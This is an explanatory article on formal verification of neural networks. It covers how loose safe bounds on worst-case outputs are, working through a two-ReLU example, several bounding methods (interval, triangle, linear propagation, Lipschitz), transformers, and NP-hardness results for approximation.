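# How loose are guaranteed bounds on a model's worst-case behaviour, and how can anyone tell?

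## What a guaranteed bound says and what it leaves unknown

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this, because the possible inputs are effectively infinite and a tester can check only some of them. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, Liu, Strong and colleagues note that a network that does well on a large sample may still go wrong on new inputs. Verification methods reason about the whole set at once. They often produce a bound, which is a number that the model's output never exceeds for any input in the set.

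*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved one such bound for 41 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The computation ran out of time on four other networks. Each network takes in five measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder and scores five possible instructions, with the lowest score marking the best choice. When the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should score low, and the proof shows that its score never exceeds 1,500. The proof does not show whether the highest score that actually occurs is 1,499 or 200.

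### The basic terms

The *output* is one chosen number computed from the model, such as a score or the difference between two scores. The *input set* contains every input the guarantee must cover, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The *worst-case value* is the largest value the output takes over the input set. High values count as bad by convention; if low values are bad instead, flipping the output's sign gives the same problem.

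A *safe bound* is a number that provably lies at or above the worst-case value. The literature also calls it a sound bound or an over-approximation. A *witness* is an actual input whose output someone has computed. Its output cannot exceed the worst-case value, so the three numbers always stand in the same order:

witness value ≤ worst-case value ≤ safe bound

*Looseness* is the safe bound minus the worst-case value, and is zero when the bound is exact. Because the worst-case value is usually unknown, people can usually compute only the *observed gap*, which is the safe bound minus the best witness value. The observed gap equals the looseness plus the difference between the worst-case value and the best witness value, so it can be larger than the looseness but never smaller.

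### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks rely on a simple operation called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Practical networks contain hundreds to millions of these units, but two are enough to show most of what matters about loose bounds:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

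| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | 1 − x |

The graph is flat at zero until x = 0, rises in a straight line to a peak at x = 0.5, and then falls, forming a tent shape. The worst-case value is the height of that peak, 0.5.

Someone who has not drawn the graph could argue that ReLU(x) is at most 1 on this input set and the other term only subtracts, so f(x) is at most 1. This correctly proves a safe bound of 1, with a looseness of 0.5. If the same person tries x = 0.3 as a witness, the output is 0.3 and the observed gap is 0.7, of which 0.5 is looseness and 0.2 is the shortfall in the search. Nobody could tell from 1 and 0.3 alone how much of the gap comes from a loose bound and how much from a poor search.

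A small observed gap is much more informative than a large one. If the safe bound is 0.52 and the witness value is 0.49, the bound is loose by at most 0.03, even if the true maximum is unknown.

### Sound, tight and complete

Soundness, tightness and completeness are easily confused. A verification method is *sound* if its bounds are never too low, *tight* if its bounds are close to the true worst case, and *complete* if it always settles the question. Liu and colleagues define soundness and completeness for a program that answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown" when asked whether a property is true. The program is sound if every "holds" is correct, and complete if it never answers "unknown" and every "violated" is correct.

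In the running example, a bound of 1,000 is sound but useless, because it is too loose to show whether the output stays below 1. The number 0.499 is an excellent estimate, but it is a thousandth below the true maximum, so it is false as a guarantee. A program that answers "holds" to every question is complete by definition, because it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist, but it is unsound and produces no bound.

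Even a method that is both sound and complete may not give a tight bound. If the question is whether f(x) stays below 10, the quick bound of 1 is enough to prove it, and no tighter bound is needed. Similarly, Katz and colleagues chose 1,500 as the threshold for the aircraft networks, and a complete method confirmed it. Repeating the check with lower and lower thresholds would close in on the worst-case value, but each check would require a new search.

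Most fast verifiers replace the set of outputs that a network can produce with a larger set of simpler shape, and take the highest value in the larger set as the bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that "Soundness comes from containment". Tightness depends on how little the larger set adds, so a verifier can be sound by design without limiting how loose its bound is.

A certifier designed to be sound can still give false guarantees. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a flaw that made an earlier published certifier approve outputs it should have rejected. Rounding errors are harder to eliminate. Many proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks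 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, warn that whether an input very close to the limit counts as a violation can depend on such numerical details. For most purposes, the effect is tiny compared with the looseness of a typical bound.

### When the quantity is a radius

Researchers often fix the requirement on the output instead, and ask how far an input can move in any direction without breaking it. This distance is the *safe radius*, also known as the minimum adversarial distortion. A larger radius is better, and the inequalities reverse, so a proof gives a lower bound on the true radius and a witness gives an upper bound.

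In the running example, the output at x = 0.8 is 0.2. If the output must stay at or below 0.4, the true safe radius around that input is 0.2, because the requirement holds down to x = 0.6. Bounding the two ReLU terms separately shows only that the output is at most 0.2 + 3r within a radius r, which proves a safe radius of about 0.067. The input x = 0.55, with output 0.45, breaks the requirement at a distance of 0.25. The proven radius is now the smallest of the three values, with 0.067 ≤ 0.2 ≤ 0.25.

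*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes a binary search for the proved radius, which is the largest radius at which the bound still gives a proof. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues had a proof at 0.025 and a counterexample at 0.05, so the true value lies between them. The gap is often wider for fast verifiers on image classifiers. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues found that the radius at which an automated attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius they could prove.

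A valid certificate rules out any violation of the requirement within the certified radius, so if a search finds one there, something is wrong with the guarantee. This happened in 2 of 100 test cases in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026).

The direction of the bound also depends on how a paper summarises results over a test set. *Robust error* is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies, or that some change within the input set can make it misclassify. *Robust accuracy* is the remaining share.

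| Quantity | A proof gives | A witness gives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | an upper limit | a lower limit |
| Safe radius | a lower limit | an upper limit |
| Robust error | an upper limit | a lower limit |
| Robust accuracy | a lower limit | an upper limit |

### What looseness costs

A loose bound does not declare a dangerous system safe. Its cost falls on safe systems, which fail to get a certificate.

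In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) test a network on an image of the digit 8. For each of the nine other digits, they compute an upper bound on that digit's score minus the score of 8. A bound below zero proves that no permitted change to the image gives the other digit the higher score. A method that needs little computation gave negative bounds for eight of the digits but +0.0355 for the digit 2, so the proof failed. Adding constraints to the method lowered the bound for the digit 2 to −0.1793, so the proof succeeded for the same network and image.

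For one digit-recognition network, Maleki and Adibi report that a slow, tighter verifier certified 22% of the test images by itself. Running a faster, looser verifier first raised the share to 36%, partly because the slow one often failed to finish. At most 48% of the images could be robust, so 12% were neither certified nor shown to be non-robust. Some published figures for robust accuracy therefore depend as much on the verifier as on the network.

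In control problems, a loose bound rules out starting states that are safe. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared their own method with an established toolbox on a simulated rover, which a small network steers past an obstacle using imperfect estimates of its position. Each method marks the starting states from which it cannot exclude a collision. The toolbox's region was 1.9 times as large as theirs when they looked half a second ahead, and 3.2 times as large at two and a half seconds. The extra states are safe, but an operator who relied on the toolbox would have to avoid them. Their own region is also an over-approximation, so the toolbox's true excess is probably larger.

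Readers can mistake "not proved" for "unsafe", and the field's own wording can add to the confusion. Maleki and Adibi describe a robust input as "verified as non-robust" only because a bound came out too high, although they explain elsewhere that a failed proof may come from a loose bound. *FAME* (2026) uses a better phrase, a "don't know" state. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) observes that a model can be hard to deceive even if it offers no way to prove this.

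It is also unsafe to assume that a failed proof is probably a false alarm. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a small network whose bound misses the requirement by 2.1. The verifier returns an input that supposedly violates the requirement, but running the network on that input shows no violation. A longer search then finds a different input that does violate the requirement.

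### Why the true value stays hidden

Bounds are useful because the worst-case value is hard to compute. An obvious way to look for it is to start from some input and keep adjusting it in whatever direction raises the output. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) explain in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that this search may stop at a point that is only higher than its surroundings, so a requirement can look satisfied even though some untried input breaks it. In the running example, a search that starts at x = −0.5 makes no progress because the graph is flat there, and it ends with a witness value of 0.

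An exact calculation has to work out which ReLUs pass their input through and which give zero. The running example has three such combinations, the rows of the first table, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their method skips most of the combinations, but proving the bound of 1,500 still took about four and a half days of computing over the 41 networks. Showing that no other input gives a higher output takes far more computing than checking a witness, which takes a single run of the network.

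The central problem in judging tightness is that people settle for a safe bound because the worst-case value is too hard to compute, but they would need to subtract that value from the bound to measure how loose it is. They can still rank methods, because the lower of two safe bounds for the same question is always the tighter one. But a ranking doesn't show how far either bound is from the worst case. On the running example, a bound of 900 is tighter than a bound of 1,000, but both are worthless. Standard test problems don't generally come with known answers either. In setting out the rules of the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues write that the ground truth for any given problem is "generally not known a priori".

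## How a bound loses precision as it is computed

The running example is the function f(x) = a − 2b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). Its worst-case value for x between −1 and 1 is 0.5, so we can see how far each bound lies above the true value. Standard methods give the following safe bounds.

| Method | Safe bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation of each ReLU | 0.75 | 0.25 |
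| Linear bounds, usual choice of line | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, best choice of line | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A joint constraint on both ReLUs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lipschitz bound, true constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz bound, summed path weights | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lipschitz bound, product of layer norms | about 3.16 | about 2.66 |

Different methods give different bounds because each discards some information about the network to save computing time. The bound must then cover cases that the discarded information would have ruled out.

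### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps two numbers for each quantity, the lowest and the highest value it could take. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on a − 2b uses the largest a and the smallest b, which gives 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. The lower bound uses the smallest a and the largest b, which gives 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. The computed range, −1 to 1, is four times as wide as the true range, 0 to 0.5.

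The separate ranges for a and b are both exact, so the whole error comes from combining them. The value a = 1 occurs only at x = 1, where b is 0.5. The value b = 0 occurs only when x is at most 0.5, where a is also at most 0.5. No input produces a = 1 and b = 0 together, but the two ranges alone don't exclude that pair.

The simplest example of this lost correlation is x − x, which is always 0. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. All the neurons in a layer read the same inputs, so a network constantly adds and subtracts related quantities. The advantage of interval arithmetic is that it takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

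### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, its *pre-activation bounds*. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0, and if l is at least 0, the output always equals z. In both cases the graph is a straight line, so linear methods handle it without error. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, has a bend in its graph between the bounds.

The triangle relaxation replaces the bent graph with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It allows any output y that satisfies three conditions:

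y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU. (A convex region has no dents, which makes it easy to optimise over.) For pre-activation bounds l and u, the triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −l × u/2. Doubling both bounds therefore quadruples the area. The area also depends on where zero lies between the bounds. Bounds of −1 and 1 give an area of 0.5, but bounds of −1.9 and 0.1, which are just as far apart, give only 0.095.

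In the running example, the input to a lies between −1 and 1, so the top edge of its triangle gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2. The bottom edges for b give b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. Putting these into a − 2b gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5, where it peaks at 1.5/2 = 0.75, and then falls. At the peak, b takes its correct value of 0, but the triangle allows a to be 0.75 when it is really 0.5. The remaining looseness of 0.25 therefore comes entirely from relaxing a. Both neurons now share the same x, which removes the impossible combination that loosened the interval bound.

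For a full network, the triangles turn verification into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. Finding the pre-activation bounds takes the most computation, because l and u for each hidden neuron need their own optimisation problems. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network can have millions of neurons, and so millions of these smaller problems. Their experiments with the best relaxation of this kind used more than 22 years of processor time.

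### Linear bound propagation

A faster approach keeps only one straight line above each ReLU and one below it. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods that do this. They start at the output and work backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until the bound depends only on the input.

In the running example, a has a positive coefficient in a − 2b, so an upper bound on f needs the line above a, which is (x + 1)/2. The coefficient of b is negative, so it needs a line below b. Any line through the origin with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays below a ReLU, which gives b ≥ s(x − 0.5). After substitution,

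f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2s(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2s)x + 0.5 + s.

A straight line reaches its maximum at one end of the interval. The value at x = 1 is 1 − s and the value at x = −1 is 3s, so the safe bound is the larger of these two. A slope of s = 0 gives a bound of 1, s = 1 gives 3, and s = 0.25 gives 0.75. All three bounds are valid, and they differ only because of the slope chosen.

Some earlier methods, including Fast-Lin and DeepZ, give the lower line the same slope as the upper line. For b that slope is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, so these methods happen to reach 0.75. DeepZ stores the result as a *zonotope*, which writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With one new unknown for each unstable neuron, e₁ and e₂, the two neurons become

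a = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and b = 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e₂.

Subtracting 2b from a leaves 0.125 + 0.25e₁ − 0.375e₂. The x terms cancel, which they could not do in interval arithmetic, and the largest possible value is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.75. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses zonotopes to verify language models, explains that zonotopes pass through linear layers directly, while each nonlinear layer needs a linear approximation plus an interval for its error. The number of unknowns grows with the network. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), practical tools sometimes remove a few unknowns to stay fast, which again loses some of the correlation.

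CROWN and DeepPoly let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one, and Salman and colleagues report that this can verify more than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. The usual rule takes a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. On the running example, this rule picks a slope of 0 and gives a bound of 1, which is looser than the bound from Fast-Lin and DeepZ, even though CROWN and DeepPoly are generally better.

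A later version, α-CROWN, searches for slopes that improve the final bound. The best bound it can find on the running example is 0.25. Ladner and colleagues describe α-CROWN as one component of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition and also adds constraints and splits problems into cases. A deliberately simple entry that used only an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN came ninth of thirteen.

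Linear bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, but memory is often the obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard implementations must fit all the network's weights and all the coefficients of the lines on a single processor.

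### Why the tightest lines can give a looser bound

It seems natural to fit each neuron as closely as possible and expect the best overall bound to follow. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, separate two meanings of "tight" that this expectation confuses. *Neuron-wise* tightness concerns how closely the lines fit one activation function, such as a ReLU. They list three ways to measure it:

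- One upper line is tighter than another if it lies below the other throughout the interval. If the lines cross, this test gives no answer.
- A line is tighter if it leaves a smaller area between itself and the function.
- A pair of lines is tightest if it has the same output range as the function.

*Network-wise* tightness concerns all the approximations together. They are tightest for a chosen output if they give the most precise range for that output.

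The two candidate lines below b show how these definitions can disagree. The lines with slopes 0 and 0.25 cross at zero, so the first test can't rank them. The area between the line and the ReLU is 0.125 for a slope of 0 and 0.375 for a slope of 0.25. A slope of 0 also keeps the lowest output at 0, while the other line drops to −0.375. Every neuron-wise test that gives an answer favours a slope of 0, but that slope produces the worse bound for the network, 1 instead of 0.75.

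This is because errors matter only where they affect the maximum. With a slope of 0, the bound on f is 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. Tilting the line makes the fit much worse at x = −1, where the bound was well below its maximum, and better at x = 1, where it was highest. The bound is then 0.75 at both ends. A rule based on b alone can't take this into account, because where the bound is highest depends on a and on the weight of −2.

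Bounding each neuron tightly does not guarantee a tight bound on the network, a result Wu and colleagues credit to earlier work. Finding the best combination of lines for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem, so most tools still choose lines neuron by neuron. For monotonic networks, though, one neuron-wise rule is known to give the tightest network bound under certain conditions. That guarantee does not extend to networks that mix positive and negative weights, such as the running example.

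### How early errors widen later ones

The lines in a relaxation depend on pre-activation bounds, which must be computed first. In the first hidden layer these bounds can be exact, since they depend only on the input set. In later layers they are computed from earlier relaxations, and any looseness in them makes the next relaxation looser.

Wu and colleagues trace this through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The hidden neurons use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. The table shows how much wider each computed range is than the true range, as a percentage of the true width, for two ways of drawing the lines.

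| Quantities | Extra width, original lines | Extra width, tighter lines |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the first hidden layer | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Inputs to the second hidden layer | 15% and 21% | 14% and 17% |
| Outputs | 72% and 72% | 67% and 49% |

Even in this tiny network, two rounds of relaxation make the output ranges more than two-thirds wider than the true ranges. Tighter lines narrow every range, but they can make one end of it slightly worse. For one output, whose true minimum is 0.127, the original lines gave a lower bound of 0.039 and the tighter lines gave 0.033.

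In ReLU networks, a loose early bound can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose the running example feeds into one more neuron, ReLU(f(x) − 0.6). Since f never exceeds 0.5, this neuron always outputs 0 and needs no relaxation. Interval arithmetic puts f between −1 and 1, so the new neuron's input appears to range from −1.6 to 0.4. A verifier must then use a triangle of area 0.32, which allows an output of up to 0.4. Bounding f with the triangle relaxation instead gives a range of −0.5 to 0.75, which shrinks the new triangle's area to about 0.08 and the largest output to 0.15, but neither method shows that the neuron always outputs 0.

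Computing the true range of each neuron would solve this, but it is as hard as the original verification problem. Wu and colleagues instead combine two estimates of that range. One is a conventional safe range, which guarantees soundness. The other comes from running 1,000 sample inputs through the network, which gives a narrower range that the neuron certainly covers. Their tool looks for a line that fits well on the narrower range and is still valid on the wider one.

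On an eight-layer network that classifies pictures of clothing, this raised the average certified radius from 0.082, with an older tool, to 0.141. But NeWise, a competing tool that uses the provably tightest rule for monotonic networks, reached 0.146 on the same network. The method that reached 0.141 improved almost every other result in the comparison.

### Constraints that link several neurons

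Relaxing each neuron separately leaves out relationships between the neurons' outputs. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Hayase and colleagues identify this as a key drawback of one family of optimisation methods. A *multi-neuron relaxation* adds constraints that each involve two or more neurons.

One such constraint is enough to make the running example exact. The inputs to a and b always differ by 0.5, and a ReLU never rises faster than its input, so a − b is at most 0.5. Since f = (a − b) − b and b is never negative, f is at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A verifier can find the same constraint by going through the possible states of the two neurons:

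- If both give zero, a − b = 0.
- If only a is active, x is at most 0.5, so a − b is at most 0.5.
- If both are active, a − b = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.
- It is impossible for only b to be active.

The constraint must hold in every state, so the verifier keeps the largest of these limits. The number of states doubles with each extra neuron, and the verifier must also choose which combinations of neurons to constrain.

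*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) limits this computation by adding joint constraints for only a few neurons. It selects two or three unstable neurons from one layer, adapting a technique that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. If the coefficients can be only −1, 0 or 1, d neurons give 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations that involve more than one of them, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

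The test covered 344 questions about whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could alter a network's output too much. Each run had a limit of 235 minutes. The three versions of the method differed only in how the verifier computed its initial bounds.

| Initial bounds | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly alone | 202 |
| DeepPoly plus joint constraints on a few neurons | 301 |
| DeepPoly plus joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 |

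The full version, which constrains nearly all neurons, should give the tightest bounds of the three, but it usually ran out of time and so solved the fewest questions. It did solve the most on one network, which contained multiplications and a softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. On that network the full version solved all 36 questions, the partial version solved 29, and DeepPoly alone solved 10. The full version took an average of 6,485 seconds on the questions it solved, compared with 54 for the partial version. The counts of solved questions therefore measure how useful the bounds are within a time limit rather than how tight they are.

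### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the output can change as the input moves. If we know the output at one point, L gives a bound everywhere else. In the running example, f(0) = 0 and no input is more than 1 away from 0, so f(x) is at most 0 + L × 1 = L.

The graph of f has slopes of 0, 1 and −1, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound is 1. The bound is loose because it allows f to rise with slope 1 all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, while f actually starts to fall at x = 0.5. More starting points would tighten the bound. The function is also 0 at −1 and 1, and every input lies within 0.5 of −1, 0 or 1, so using these three points with the true constant gives a bound of exactly 0.5.

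The true constant is hard to compute for large networks, so people often use a larger value instead. One option is to multiply the weights along each path from the input to the output and add up the absolute values of the products. The path through a contributes 1 and the path through b contributes 2, so the total is 3. But when both neurons are active, their effects have opposite signs and partly cancel, giving an actual slope of 1 − 2 = −1, and taking absolute values removes this cancellation.

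Another common choice is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch a change in its input. Moving x by 1 moves both neurons' inputs by 1, a combined distance of √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the first layer's norm is √2. The output weights are 1 and −2, so the last layer's norm is √(1² + 2²) = √5. The product is √10, or about 3.16.

Both norms are correct, but the two worst cases cannot happen together. The last layer stretches a change by √5 only if the two neurons move in opposite directions, with b moving twice as far as a, but the first layer always moves their inputs equally and in the same direction. This kind of error multiplies with depth. If each layer's norm in a ten-layer network is 1.5 times the stretch that actually occurs there, the product is about 58 times too large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) criticises Lipschitz constraints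 for this reason, saying that they "compound pessimistically across layers".

The product also does not depend on the input set. The running example is flat between −1 and 0, but the product is still 3.16. This is a weakness for any single question, but one calculation covers every possible input, which is useful to someone with many questions.

### Awkward input sets

A bound can lose precision before the verifier analyses the network, if the verifier cannot represent the exact set of allowed inputs. Suppose that x must lie either between −1 and 0 or between 0.9 and 1. The worst-case value is then 0.1, at x = 0.9. A verifier that accepts only a single interval must cover everything from −1 to 1, and it returns 0.5 even if it solves that problem exactly. This bound is 0.4 too high for the original question, and no improvement in how the verifier handles ReLUs will reduce that error.

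The effect can be much larger with many inputs. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If the Euclidean length of the change to the image is at most r, the sum of the pixel changes can reach r × √784 = 28r. If a verifier replaces the ball of allowed changes with the smallest box around it, every pixel can change by r at the same time, so the sum can reach 784r, which is 28 times as much.

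Text causes a similar difficulty. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word and its permitted synonyms form a few separate points. A box around those points also contains combinations of numbers that correspond to no word, and a safe bound over the box has to cover them.

### What attention adds

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to move information between words. For each pair of words, an attention layer multiplies two lists of numbers, a *query* and a *key*, entry by entry and adds the products to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of lists, the *values*.

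Attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, whereas an ordinary ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. If a query and a key each have a single entry x between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1. But interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1, because it allows the two copies of x to have opposite signs.

Linear constraints also leave a gap. If two quantities vary independently over ranges of widths w and v, the tightest convex relaxation of their product can still be off by up to w × v/4. Two ranges of width 2 give an error of up to 1, and doubling both widths multiplies the error by four. Each attention score in the smallest version of GPT-2 adds up 64 of these products, so many small errors can accumulate.

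Bounding softmax loses correlation in a different way. With two scores s and t, the weight on the first word is eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the numerator is at most 2.72 and the denominator is at least 0.74, so their ratio gives an upper bound of about 3.69 for a weight that can never exceed 1. The bound is this loose because the calculation lets eˢ be large in the numerator and small in the denominator at the same time. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + eᵗ⁻ˢ), where each score appears only once, gives the true maximum of about 0.88.

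Even with this repair, the next step loses precision. Either weight can reach 0.88, but not both at once, because they add up to 1. If both words have a value of 1, their weighted average is exactly 1 whatever the scores are, but a verifier that bounds the two weights separately gets an upper bound of 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76. When the values are uncertain too, the verifier must bound another set of products, each weight times its value, and the resulting ranges then enter the next layer.

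The transformers in standard verification tests are still small. The two networks in the 2026 competition's vision-transformer benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. The same competition included a conventional image classifier with 138 million.

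## What theory can say about the size of the error

Looseness was easy to measure in the running example because we could subtract the known worst-case value, 0.5, from the bound. For a real network, the next best thing is an *error bound*, a guaranteed limit on the looseness. An *a priori* error bound is known before anyone runs the computation. A theorem that a method's safe bounds are never more than 10% too high would be an example. An *a posteriori* error bound is calculated from the result, and the observed gap is the simplest example. Most of the theory concerns a priori error bounds, and most of its results are negative.

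### Why no fast method can promise a small error

Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete. Many of the results below use the related term *NP-hard*. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but this belief, written P ≠ NP, is unproved, and the results below depend on it.

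Some problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* gives the example of MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them. No known fast method always finds the best division, but a simple one always gets at least half as many links as the best. A verifier with a similar guarantee on its error would be very useful.

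*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that shows why guaranteeing a close bound on a network's worst-case value is NP-hard. The construction turns a logic puzzle with m conditions, each like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", into a network with one hidden layer. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each condition. Its worst-case value is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of conditions that any true-or-false assignment leaves unmet. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles whose conditions can all hold together from puzzles where at most 90% can.

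With 600 conditions, the worst-case value is therefore either 200 or at most 180. Suppose a fast verifier always gave safe bounds below 10/9 of the worst-case value. Its bound would be at least 200 in the first case, because a safe bound is never below the worst-case value, and below 200 in the second. Checking whether the bound is below 200 would settle the puzzle, so no such verifier exists unless P = NP. A fast verifier can't guarantee a fixed limit on the error either, for the same reason, because the gap between the two cases is m/30 and grows with the puzzle. If its bounds were never more than 50 too high, it would settle every puzzle with more than 1,500 conditions.

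*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard, so even a weaker guarantee, such as "never more than 1,000 times too high", is hard to provide. The proof starts from a graph whose points have k colours and asks whether it contains one point of each colour such that every pair is linked. It then builds a network with one input per colour and gives each point a code number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The network's output gains up to 1 for each input that matches the code number of a point of its colour, and up to 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum matches that of a linked pair.

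For three colours, the maximum is 3 + 3 = 6 if a fully linked trio exists and at most 5 if it doesn't. Subtracting 5 and applying a final ReLU makes these values 1 and 0. A bound of at most 1,000 times the worst-case value would have to be 0 in the second case, so it would again reveal whether a trio exists. The network's output always lies between 0 and 1, so 1 is a safe bound that needs no analysis. Its error is at most 1, and no fast method can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

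*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that no fast method can guarantee that its proved safe radius is within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, though this only indicates the scale because the theorem concerns the limit of large n. The proof uses the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Each input stands for a set and starts at 0. The output turns positive only if every item belongs to some set whose input is close to 1, so the total change needed is almost exactly the number of sets chosen.

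This theorem applies only when distance is measured by the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the changes to all inputs. Most image benchmarks limit the largest change to any single pixel. Under that measure, switching on fifty inputs is no larger a change than switching on one, so the argument doesn't apply. The proof also counts each maximum or minimum operation as a single neuron. Building these operations from ReLUs takes more neurons, which would lower the constant in front of the logarithm, but the logarithm would remain.

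### Restrictions that do not help much

The problem stays hard under most of the restrictions researchers have tried, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come only from large or contrived networks.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification remains NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than four neurons, so the difficulty comes from depth. They also study networks that repeatedly take their own output as their next input, as happens when a controller steers a vehicle step by step. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether the system ever reaches a given region.

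Having few inputs makes the exact maximum easier to compute, up to a point. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one, so a computer can find the exact maximum by checking the regions one at a time. With n neurons in one hidden layer and d inputs, there are on the order of nᵈ regions. For 1,000 neurons, that is about a million regions with two inputs, but 10³⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues show that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP) holds, because the running time of any exact method must then have an exponent that grows in proportion to d.

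Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, Soltanalian shows that no exact verifier has a fast average running time on noisy versions of every network. The difficulty of contrived networks therefore doesn't come only from weights that line up perfectly. The proof adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for weights no larger than 1. The noise rarely changes the answer because the gap between the two cases and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, and the gap is larger. With at least 64 conditions, the chance of a change is below 0.04%.

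Allowing the verifier some tolerance doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bournez and colleagues consider a version of the problem in which the verifier only has to distinguish networks whose output can come within a distance δ of a forbidden region from networks whose output always stays more than 2δ away. For networks in between, either answer is accepted. The problem is still NP-complete for networks six neurons wide, with ReLU or with smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

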